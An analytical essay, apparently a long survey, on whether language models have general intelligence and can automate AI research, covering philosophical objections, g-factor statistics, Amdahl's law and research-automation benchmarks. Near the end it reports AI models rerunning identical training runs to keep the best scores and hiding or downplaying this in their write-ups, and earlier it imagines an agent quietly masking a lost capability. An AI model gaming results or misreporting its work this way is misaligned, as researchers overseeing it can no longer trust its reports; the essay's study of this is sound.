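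Maudlin's better argument is that inferring intelligence from behaviour always relies on background information. When a person answers a hard question, we know that the answer came from a human brain, and usually that the person wasn't secretly using a phone. He compares this with recognising fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not for someone who knows that many people have been making imitation fruit. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* makes a related complaint, that the AI industry uses language to manufacture the signs people look for as evidence of thought.

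This is a good reason to ask for more evidence from a model than from a person. Researchers can give a model problems that imitation would not help with, or try to find out how it produces its answers. They are still far from a full account of how models produce answers. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, acknowledges that nobody has a detailed explanation of how models' abilities emerged.

Another commenter asked Maudlin whether some level of performance could persuade him by itself, and he said no. His disagreement with Chen and colleagues is therefore partly about what counts as evidence, so no benchmark score will settle it.

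### Objections that deny only generality

Other critics can accept that models are intelligent in some sense. They deny that this intelligence is general.

Some objections concern agency. Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not form their own goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine answering accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, who describes himself as a novice in the subject, replied on Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly requires three abilities: transferring knowledge between domains, forming new goals in new situations, and pursuing them adaptively. An oracle might be intelligent without being able to form new goals or pursue them adaptively.

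Conner's conditions are reasonable, and agents now partly meet them. An agent whose first approach fails will often set itself a different intermediate goal, but its overall goal normally comes from someone else. This limitation matters little for answering questions or proving a given theorem, but it matters more for research, where deciding what to work on is part of the job.

A second objection is that models have no body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that physical limitations did not make Stephen Hawking less intelligent. Conner thinks the comparison with Hawking is unfair, because Hawking was a human being with a body and aims of his own. He adds that the usual argument for embodiment is that a system becomes generally intelligent by acting on its surroundings and adapting to what happens, which does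 not require a human body.

Daniel Story found a problem with defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do. If controlling movement is one of those tasks, the alien on the radio might be highly intelligent without being generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues could say that "almost all" allows for this exception, but much of everyday human thinking guides physical action, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is on Marcus's list of tests. The lack of a body is much stronger evidence against human-level ability across the whole range of tasks than against the claim about AI research, most of which happens on computers.

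Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the comment in *Nature* and published a longer version online, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that similar outputs can come from very different processes. They cite a 1964 psychology experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons also succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but this does not mean that they could reason flexibly about people.

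Their example from AI is a study in which humans and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when told that the matter was uncertain.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues mostly deny that current models are general. They acknowledge "impressive gains in narrow competence" but say that models lack robustness, persistent goals and reliable performance in new situations. In places they go further and accuse their opponents of confusing statistical approximation with "intelligence itself". Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that models lack generality.

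Their examples also suggest how to settle the question. The reason to think the pigeons lacked a concept of a person is that they would fail other tests that anyone with the concept would pass. The news study also found a difference in behaviour once the researchers looked beyond the final ratings. If two processes gave the same results in every new situation, the difference between them would not matter for generality. A difference in process is therefore a good reason to test models in unfamiliar conditions, but it does not show that they will fail.

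Quattrociocchi and colleagues' economic evidence is less useful. They cite a 2025 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI automation would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That forecast depends on how many tasks firms find it profitable to automate as well as on what models can do.

Some critics doubt that general intelligence is a single thing even in people. Chen and colleagues set this view aside, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran identified as the important step in their argument. *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the comment's title question is yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in restricted areas and far below human ability in others. Schneider uses this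 idea to criticise the assumption that AI must progress from narrow to general to superhuman. If general intelligence is only a label for a set of related abilities, it cannot explain why a model has them, and step 4 of the argument fails.

### The general factor in human test scores

Psychologists have studied a similar question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that scores on two tests rise together in perfect proportion and 0 means that there is no such tendency. The average correlation between a wide range of human ability tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

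Spearman proposed that one underlying ability, which he called *g*, was responsible. To see how statisticians look for such a factor, suppose that many people take tests in mathematics, coding and history, and that each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5:

| | Mathematics | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coding | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| History | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

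The aim is to find out how much of the variation in all three tests a single score can capture:

1. Rescale each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of how spread out they are) of 1. The total variance is then 3.
2. Add up each person's three scores. The variance of this sum is the sum of all nine numbers in the table, or 3 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 6.
3. Divide the sum by √3, so that the squares of the three weights add up to 1. This divides the variance by 3, which leaves 2.

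A single general score therefore captures 2 of the 3 units of variance, or 67%. Statisticians call this score the first principal component because no other weighting of the tests captures more variance. The remaining third comes from differences within a person's results, such as being better at mathematics than at history.

For K tests that all have the same correlation r with one another, the share is:

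(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Short batteries of tests produce high percentages almost automatically. The formula gives 33% even for three unrelated tests. At a correlation of 0.5, it gives 67% for three tests, 60% for five and 54% for twelve.

The 67% might come from one ability. If half the variance on each test comes from *g* and the other half from something specific to that test, every correlation will be 0.5. But three unrelated skills, such as logic, memory and careful reading, could produce exactly the same table. If mathematics draws equally on logic and memory, coding on logic and reading, and history on memory and reading, then each pair of tests shares one skill out of two. Every correlation is again 0.5 and the first component again captures 67%, even though no skill contributes to all three tests.

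*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts that Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of this second kind in 1916. A more recent theory is that abilities help each other develop. For example, a child who reads well will learn more from a mathematics textbook. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the pattern. The pattern is very well established, but psychologists still disagree about its cause. General factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95, and they predict school results and job performance.

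### Looking for a general factor in models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) takes this approach and describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

The largest of these studies is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). For the journal version, they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from a public website in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive, averaging 0.73. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one dominant factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released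 between February 2019 and December 2025, but only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science.

| Test-takers | Number of tests | Variance that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| People, in typical studies | Varies | 40–50% |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 | 66% |
| 156 models (Haznitrama and colleagues) | 10 | 75% |
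| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 | 90% |

The general factor looks stronger in models than in people, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Krakauer's battery has only five tests, and the formula gives 60% for people on five tests with typical correlations. Ilić and Gignac point out that most of their tests were much longer than tests for people, which makes the scores more precise and raises the correlations. On their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Their tests were also mainly verbal, and none measured spatial ability. They declined to call the factor intelligence because it might represent what models learned from training data rather than an ability to solve new problems.

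The factor may not extend to every skill. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models several tests from neuropsychology, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a visual pattern. On the version with images, the models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, this estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval extends from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models' overall scores on the neuropsychological tests correlated strongly with the benchmark average, at 0.86. The best models tested were from 2025, so newer models may have less difficulty with images.

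Krakauer's title refers to a decline in how much of the variance on four benchmarks a single component explains. The share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven models from April to September 2024, and 64% for four later models. Krakauer suggests that early developers all trained larger models on more data, which improved every skill together, and that later developers began to specialise.

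The fall to 64% is weak evidence, because four models are too few to test statistically. A second factor did not pass the statistical test Krakauer used in any of the periods with enough data. Some of the decline could also come from the benchmarks. When the best models all score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are small and partly random, which lowers correlations even if the models' abilities haven't changed.

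Krakauer also argues that the general factor masks trade-offs, with improvement in one ability coming at the expense of another. After subtracting the factor from the scores on the five benchmarks, he found negative correlations for seven of the ten pairs, with an average of −0.24. But simple arithmetic produces most of this effect. If the general score is close to a plain average, the remainders for each model must add up to roughly zero, so a model above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests of about equal weight and similar leftover variance, the average correlation would be about −0.25 for any group of models. The pairs that remain positively correlated may still be informative. They include competition mathematics with advanced science, and school arithmetic with coding.

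### What a correlation between models leaves out

All these studies compare models with each other, but the premise is about the abilities inside a single model. The quality of physics and history departments is correlated across universities because those with large budgets tend to have better departments in both subjects, but the historians are not using the physicists' abilities.

A model's size could play the same role as the budget. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined this more directly with 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between the tasks was 0.64. Kearns then used each model's size to predict its scores. The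 errors in these predictions had a lower average correlation across tasks, 0.48.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for model size. The results support a more modest conclusion, since the correlation between what remains after adjusting for size is still substantial, at 0.48. In Kearns's preferred analysis, the dominant factor splits into two large factors and a smaller one. However, almost the same split appears without adjusting for size, as long as the analysis allows for scores levelling off near the bottom and top of the scale, so this change of scale seems to be responsible for the split.

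Time has a similar effect, because newer models usually have more computing power, more data and better training methods, so they do better on almost everything. When Krakauer removed the straight-line improvement with release date, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. This correction is useful, but it cannot remove every difference in effort. Two models released in the same month may have had very different budgets, and companies seldom publish enough detail to adjust for this.

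In an extreme case, several companies might each sell a package of four separate programs, one for each of the four skills, with richer companies building better versions of all four. Scores on the four skills would be highly correlated across packages, and a factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though no package had any general ability.

Models can also have strong general ability without a general factor appearing in the statistics. If every frontier model had the same general ability, the differences between them would come only from their specialities. A decline in Krakauer's factor is therefore compatible with models becoming more general. A strong factor doesn't show how capable the models are either, since a group of very weak models could produce one too.

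Evidence of transfer would bear directly on the premise. An experiment could work like this:

1. Researchers make two copies of one model.
2. They give the first copy extra training on theorem proving. The second gets the same amount of training on material unrelated to any of the four skills.
3. They test both copies on new problems in coding, question answering and website operation, having checked that no similar problems were in either set of training material.

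Suppose the extra training raised the first copy's theorem-proving score by 20 points and its coding score by 8, while the second copy's coding score rose by 2. Then about 6 points of the first copy's coding gain came from practicing proofs, or 0.3 points for every point gained in theorem proving. Repeating the experiment in both directions for every pair of skills would give 12 such figures. If nearly all were close to zero, the model would resemble the package of separate programs. Consistently large figures would be good evidence for a shared capacity.

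Transfer from theorem proving to operating websites, or to judging which of two experiments is more worthwhile, would be much stronger evidence of a general ability than transfer to coding. Lean proofs are written in a programming language, so transfer to coding would be unsurprising.

Language models provide some evidence of this kind. As Kearns recounts, Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2019 that training larger models only to predict internet text also improved them at a range of other language tasks. Nobody had to build a separate system for each one. This difference from the package of programs is the best reason to think that the skills have something in common. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the internet contains many examples of people summarising, translating and answering questions, so the models had in a sense practised these tasks.

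Evidence from later training is less favourable. The recent acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in mathematics and programming, where practice is easiest to generate. If that practice had greatly strengthened one general capacity, progress in other areas should have sped up about as much. Perhaps it did and existing benchmarks measure it badly, but the simpler explanation is that much of what models gain from such practice is limited to similar tasks.

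Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators can measure generality directly, as performance over a wide and varied set of tasks, without assuming an underlying intelligence. For someone who wants to know how broad a model is, this seems right, and it makes the second premise unnecessary. The argument about AI research can't drop the premise as easily, because it draws a conclusion from four tested skills about work that the tests did not include. Its defenders need either evidence that those skills transfer to that work or direct tests of the work.

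## Working out whether AI research consists of these skills

The argument's third premise is that AI research consists of the kind of work models already do when they answer questions, prove theorems, write code and operate websites. The premise supports a conclusion about AI research only if these four skills cover what researchers do. Research is information processing in a loose sense, since researchers do nearly all of it by reading, thinking and typing. That description also fits writing a novel or managing a pension fund, so it doesn't show that the four skills cover research.

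### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early version is in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British mathematician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He assumed that the machine is already better than people at every intellectual activity. The argument about today's models instead infers the ability to do research from a few skills, so Good's reasoning doesn't support it.

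The engineer Eric Drexler started from the parts of research instead. A slide from a 2019 talk, Drexler's *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, defines research and development as "A bunch of tasks to automate". Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives the argument in three steps:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
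2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research.

Drexler's main point is that automating AI research does not require one general agent, because many specialised services could each do a part and some could coordinate the others. The argument is valid, but it starts from a hypothesis about future AI, as Drexler says, so it can't show that the models of 2026 can do every part. He also noted that software at the time could search for better neural network designs, but only within a range that a person had defined. He expected defining that range to depend on human insight for some time.

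Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a similar idea in 2021 in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. He used the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or several. For example, some systems might write papers, others might check them for errors, and "manager" systems might allocate the work. Karnofsky introduced the term partly to avoid arguments about AGI, because he thought something narrower would be enough to transform the world.

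Both proposals make it plausible that narrow systems could automate research. But both require systems for all the activities research involves, so four skills are enough only if they cover every one.

### What AI researchers do

A vague description of research can easily make the premise look true. O\*NET, the American government's occupational database, lists 15 tasks for its closest match to an AI researcher. The first is to analyse problems to "develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which frontier models plainly do already. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) replaces such descriptions with more than sixty tasks in six categories. One task, for example, is watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. The paper splits a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also rates how far current AI automates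 each task, from 0 (not used) to 5 (done with little or no human involvement), but calls these ratings quite subjective.

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*. They described their work as a loop of creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Six stressed that planning and hypotheses are extremely important, although these seem to take little dedicated time. All eight said that engineering and debugging take a lot of time. They expected these tasks to be easier to automate than choosing research directions or analysing results. Agents already do much of the coding that some interviewees thought would need human direction for years, so the forecasts are dated, but the stages of the work have probably changed less.

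The table divides the loop more finely and gives a rough match between each stage and the four skills.

| Stage | Closest of the four skills | What the skill leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Answering questions, for knowledge of earlier work | Judging which question is worth the time and money |
| Form a hypothesis | Answering questions, occasionally proving theorems | Telling a good idea from one that merely sounds good |
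| Design the experiment | Writing code, in part | Choosing a fair comparison |
| Write the code | Writing code | Little, if the design is clear |
| Run it | Writing code, operating websites | Computer chips and waiting time |
| Interpret the result | Answering questions, in part | Noticing a problem that nobody asked about |
| Decide what comes next | None | Weighing another experiment against giving up |

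The four skills cover the middle of the table best. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in the available benchmarks, which mainly test software engineering rather than the ability to generate or prioritise ideas.

Some researchers think the rest of AI research will be easy to automate. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One researcher at a frontier company said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. A professor described much of research as an enormous search through the decisions that affect how well a model performs, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. If that is right, good code and enough computing power could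 replace a lot of judgement.

Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that AI can easily generate many ideas, but that it is hard to tell the good ones from the bad. A PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data.

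These interviews are better evidence about what the work involves than about how researchers in general see its future. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample was not random. Participants at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of the latest models, but they also had more incentive to believe in them.

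### A small project from start to finish

One of the test tasks that Owen showed to researchers was to change how a language model uses attention, the mechanism that lets it draw on earlier text. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every token before it, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for n tokens. A document of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 5 billion. With one form of sparse attention, the model compares each token with only the nearest 1,000, which takes about 100 million comparisons, or a fiftieth as many. An imaginary project built around this task might go as follows:

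1. **Choose a question.** A team finds that its model is too expensive to run on long documents. It could try sparse attention, faster chips or a method of summarising documents first, or decide that another problem matters more.
2. **Form a hypothesis.** The team guesses that distant tokens seldom affect the answer, so ignoring them will do little harm.
3. **Design the experiment.** The modified model will need some further training to adapt. The team gives an unmodified copy the same extra training, because otherwise it could not separate the effect of the training from the effect of the change.
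4. **Write the code.** A programmer replaces the attention function. Setting the window to the full length of the document should reproduce the original model's output, which is a useful automatic check.
5. **Run it.** Somebody reserves chips, starts the training and restarts it after a hardware fault.
6. **Interpret the result.** The average score falls from 80% to 79%, which looks like a small price. But one question in 30 depends on a detail from much earlier in the document, and on those questions the score has fallen from 70% to 40%. They account for the whole drop in the average.
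7. **Decide what comes next.** The team could abandon the idea, let a few tokens see the whole document, or try the method on a much larger model at many times the cost.

A frontier model could help at every stage, by listing known kinds of sparse attention, writing the new function and watching the training run. Theorem proving would contribute little, because a proof could establish how many comparisons the method saves but not how much accuracy it loses, which has to be measured by experiment.

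The list of skills doesn't cover recognising that long documents are the problem worth solving, or being suspicious of a one-point drop. A model can easily work out whether performance on distant details has suffered if someone asks it, but a researcher has to think of the question.

The task in Owen's interviews leaves out most of this. The agent gets a codebase and a trained model, and has to modify the model to use sparse attention, train it and report its performance. The agent starts at about stage 4, after people have made the most important choices. Five of the eight researchers still thought that AI able to do such tasks would significantly speed up research. They could be right even if the AI never chose a question, because it would take over the slow stages.

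### Why having the parts may not give the whole

Models that could do each stage well on its own might still do badly at a whole project, because the stages are not really separate. Owen's interviewees described smaller loops inside the main one, in which a bug or an odd result leads to a new hypothesis and a new experiment. Whoever is fixing the code therefore has to recognise when a technical problem is a finding. In the sparse attention project, an agent told to repair the drop in accuracy might adjust settings until the average recovered and never report that the model had lost track of distant details.

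Two of Owen's interviewees also doubted that people could hand the coding to AI and still do the thinking themselves. One said that writing the code yourself, and seeing every decision it requires, is part of doing good research on something new. This is a problem for a team in which AI writes the code and people interpret the results, but it would be less of one for a single AI system that did both, provided it kept good enough notes.

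Drexler and Karnofsky propose solving the problem of combining the parts by treating coordination as another part and building a system for it. This works in principle, but it adds coordination to the list of skills, and success at coding or theorem proving does not show that models have it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) agrees that people are still better at picking worthwhile problems, judging whether a result is reliable and recognising when to abandon an approach. But it argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between, it says, comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is good at that work.

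Anthropic sells Claude, but its description of the work is credible because it knows first-hand how a frontier model is built. However, it underestimates how much judgement the routine work takes. Epoch AI's example of a task that requires "taste" is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training, and such decisions are a routine part of scaling. A wrong decision can waste a lot of computing power even if all the code is correct.

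Models may also be able to learn judgement. Anthropic suggests that research taste could be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. Good made a related point about chess, where many ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. Getting feedback is the difficulty, because a chess game can be over in minutes, while the value of a research direction may take years to become clear. Karnofsky proposed training one AI system to recognise original papers from their later citation counts, then using its judgements to train another system that is given only the papers. That might work, although fashionable topics and famous authors also attract citations.

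### How much faster research could get

AI could speed up research a great deal without doing all of it. A standard formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, gives the effect on a whole project when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

- p is the share of the project's original time that goes on the part AI speeds up.
- s is how many times faster that part becomes.

A project might take 100 days, 80 of them spent on coding and debugging. If AI does this work 20 times faster, the 80 days become four. The other 20 days do not change, so the project takes 24 days, which is about 4.2 times faster. Even if this work took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never be more than five times faster.

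| Share of the time that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part is 20 times faster | Overall speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |
| 100% | 20 | No limit |

In the 80% case, making AI twice as fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 4.2 to 4.5. Extending AI's help to 90% of the time instead would raise it to 6.9. Once AI is fast at coding, whether it can help with other work therefore matters more than whether it can code even faster.

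In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky considers this the weakest point in his own case for explosive progress. AI might automate 99% of what science needs, but progress could still be held up by the remaining 1%, such as getting permission to run an experiment. In the table, p is a share of time, not of tasks, so the maximum speed-up of 100 times at 99% may not apply when AI automates 99% of the tasks. If one task in a hundred takes up half of the project's time, automating the other 99 can at most double the speed.

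The distinction also supports the other side. If choosing questions and interpreting results take little time, people could keep doing both without slowing research much. Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure is 5%, research could be up to 20 times faster with people still making all of those decisions. Each person would then have to direct up to 20 times as many projects just as well, and check far more output. Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes.

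The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects in the same way. If coding takes almost no time, they may test ten ideas instead of one. That could be much more valuable than finishing one project sooner, or much less if nine of the ideas are poor. For similar reasons, one of Owen's interviewees warned that the hours AI saves are an unreliable guide to its effect on progress.

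### Computing power and experiment time

Some of the remaining time is computing time rather than human work. Experiments need chips, and a model that thinks faster does not make a training run finish sooner. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Computing power came up as a limit in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, although some of the researchers thought engineers could deal with it.

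The main question is whether more thinking can replace more experiments. Suppose a project needs ten days of human work followed by ten days of computing. AI that does the human work 20 times faster cuts the total from 20 days to 10.5, making the project 1.9 times as fast. If AI also designs better experiments that need only half the computing time, the total falls to 5.5 days, which is 3.6 times as fast. Economists would call thinking and computing power substitutes to the extent that more of one can make up for less of the other. Where it can't, computing time limits how much extra thinking can speed up research.

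The evidence is mixed on whether better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that the answer depends on how big the experiments have to be. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce one. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in a very large model. But they can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this.

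A more optimistic line of evidence concerns how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In a common model, software improves at a rate proportional to L^λ / A^β:

- L is the amount of research labour.
- A is how good the software already is.
- λ is how much extra labour helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β is how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

If AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if r = λ/β is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Anson Ho and Whitfill estimated r at 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that, at such values, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

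This calculation assumes that AI is already doing all of the research, so it cannot support the premise that models can do research. It also assumes that nothing else limits progress, including a shortage of chips for experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. This might worsen the shortage, because those AI researchers would use chips that could otherwise run experiments and would also propose more experiments to run.

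METR (2026) is a note on a paper that two METR researchers wrote with seven other economists. METR lists several things that could cause an acceleration to slow and stop, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. It does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but it calls the paper's numerical estimates "very loose". The most uncertain quantity in the paper is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The economic models are currently more useful for identifying what AI companies should measure than for predicting what will happen.

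### Why neither conclusion settles the other

A system could automate AI research without matching humans across the whole range of tasks. It would not need to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, follow a film or comfort a friend. In Drexler's collection of services, no single member would need broad abilities. AI research may also be easier to automate than most professions. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success and takes place inside companies that keep detailed records of it. An agent can often test a change to a training method quickly, whereas one designing a drug has to wait for results from living cells or patients.

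A system could have human-level general intelligence without being able to do AI research. Nearly all adults have general intelligence at the human level, by definition, but very few of them could run an AI research project. A system that matched the median adult on every cognitive task would therefore be at human level but of little use as a researcher. Most adults could learn some of the work, so we would also need to know whether the system could learn it. Drexler notes that even a system with a fully general learning algorithm, which could acquire any particular competence, would not necessarily have acquired it.

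Whether human-level intelligence includes the ability to do AI research depends on which people set the level. If human-level means matching the best experts at virtually every cognitive task, a system that met the standard could do AI research, because it is one of those tasks. The same reasoning applies to Good's definition of ultraintelligence. But excellence at AI research would not show that a system matched the best doctors or novelists.

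A system that automated AI research might build a successor with much broader abilities, which is why many people care more about whether AI can automate this research than about the label "AGI". But the successor's abilities would not show that the original system had general intelligence.

Since research needs more than the four skills, the best evidence would come from giving a model an open question and judging what it finds. When Kirgis and colleagues tried this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), the agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

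## Testing models on AI research directly

Direct tests of AI research differ mainly in how much people decide before the agent starts. In the most constrained tests, people choose the problem and define a score, and the agent only has to raise the score. In the most open tests, the agent gets a question and has to work out what would count as an answer. Frontier models now sometimes beat experts at raising a score, but they have mostly done badly on tests without one.

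### Raising a fixed score

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. In 2026 the company Prime Intellect had agents search through ways of training this model and reported that the agents beat its human baseline. Kirgis and colleagues list several similar results, including one in which agents outperformed people at using a weaker model to train a stronger one.

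A training speedrun suits agents well because attempts are easy to judge by time and a quality threshold, and a small model trains quickly enough for an agent to try many changes. But people had already decided that faster training was worth pursuing, and a change that speeds up a small model may not help a large one. The result is therefore good evidence that agents are skilled at search, but weak evidence about their ability to do the rest of research.

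In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure research judgement separately from coding. Their benchmark has eight problems in areas such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single chip. The researcher reads the results and proposes the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. A program scores each submission on two sets of data. The researcher sees only one of the scores, and the final result depends on the other.

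Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts had the same budgets and the same coding model, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard, so models had to beat the best of a few people rather than the best of all 24.

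The main measure compares how much chip time a model and an expert need to reach the same score. If a model takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, but its interval extended below 1, so it may not have beaten the experts. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. Multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude from one problem to another, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure.

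The models' final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can diverge because progress on a problem usually levels off. Suppose an expert's score rises by only 2% in the last 20 hours. A model whose score is 2% higher throughout will match the expert's final result in half the time, and get a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 therefore means that it needed much less computing time, which is valuable when chips are scarce, but not that its results were 2.3 times as good.

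The experts were also better at telling real improvements from luck. In the strongest human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, people first measured how much the score varied between identical training runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

### Inventing a method

A model can do well on TasteVal by combining and adjusting known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' final answers, and found none with a major component missing from the published literature. The experts' submissions had no such component either, so this may reflect what anyone can do with 40 hours on one chip.

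Epoch AI's InnovationEval requires more invention. As Owen and Bye (2026) explain in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to devise a new method for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times TasteVal's budget, and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared their gains with those of its target, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

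On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15%. Even that small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its repeats in its write-up at all. If the scores of identical runs typically vary by one point around their average, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above that average, even if the method does nothing. The models also described their methods at length without making clear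 that the methods barely helped or already existed. People would therefore have to check all of the models' research, which cancels some of the benefit of delegating it.

Knowing the method was not enough to solve the task. Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, tried to implement the technique but gave up after several poor results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had expected the main difficulty to be coming up with ideas.

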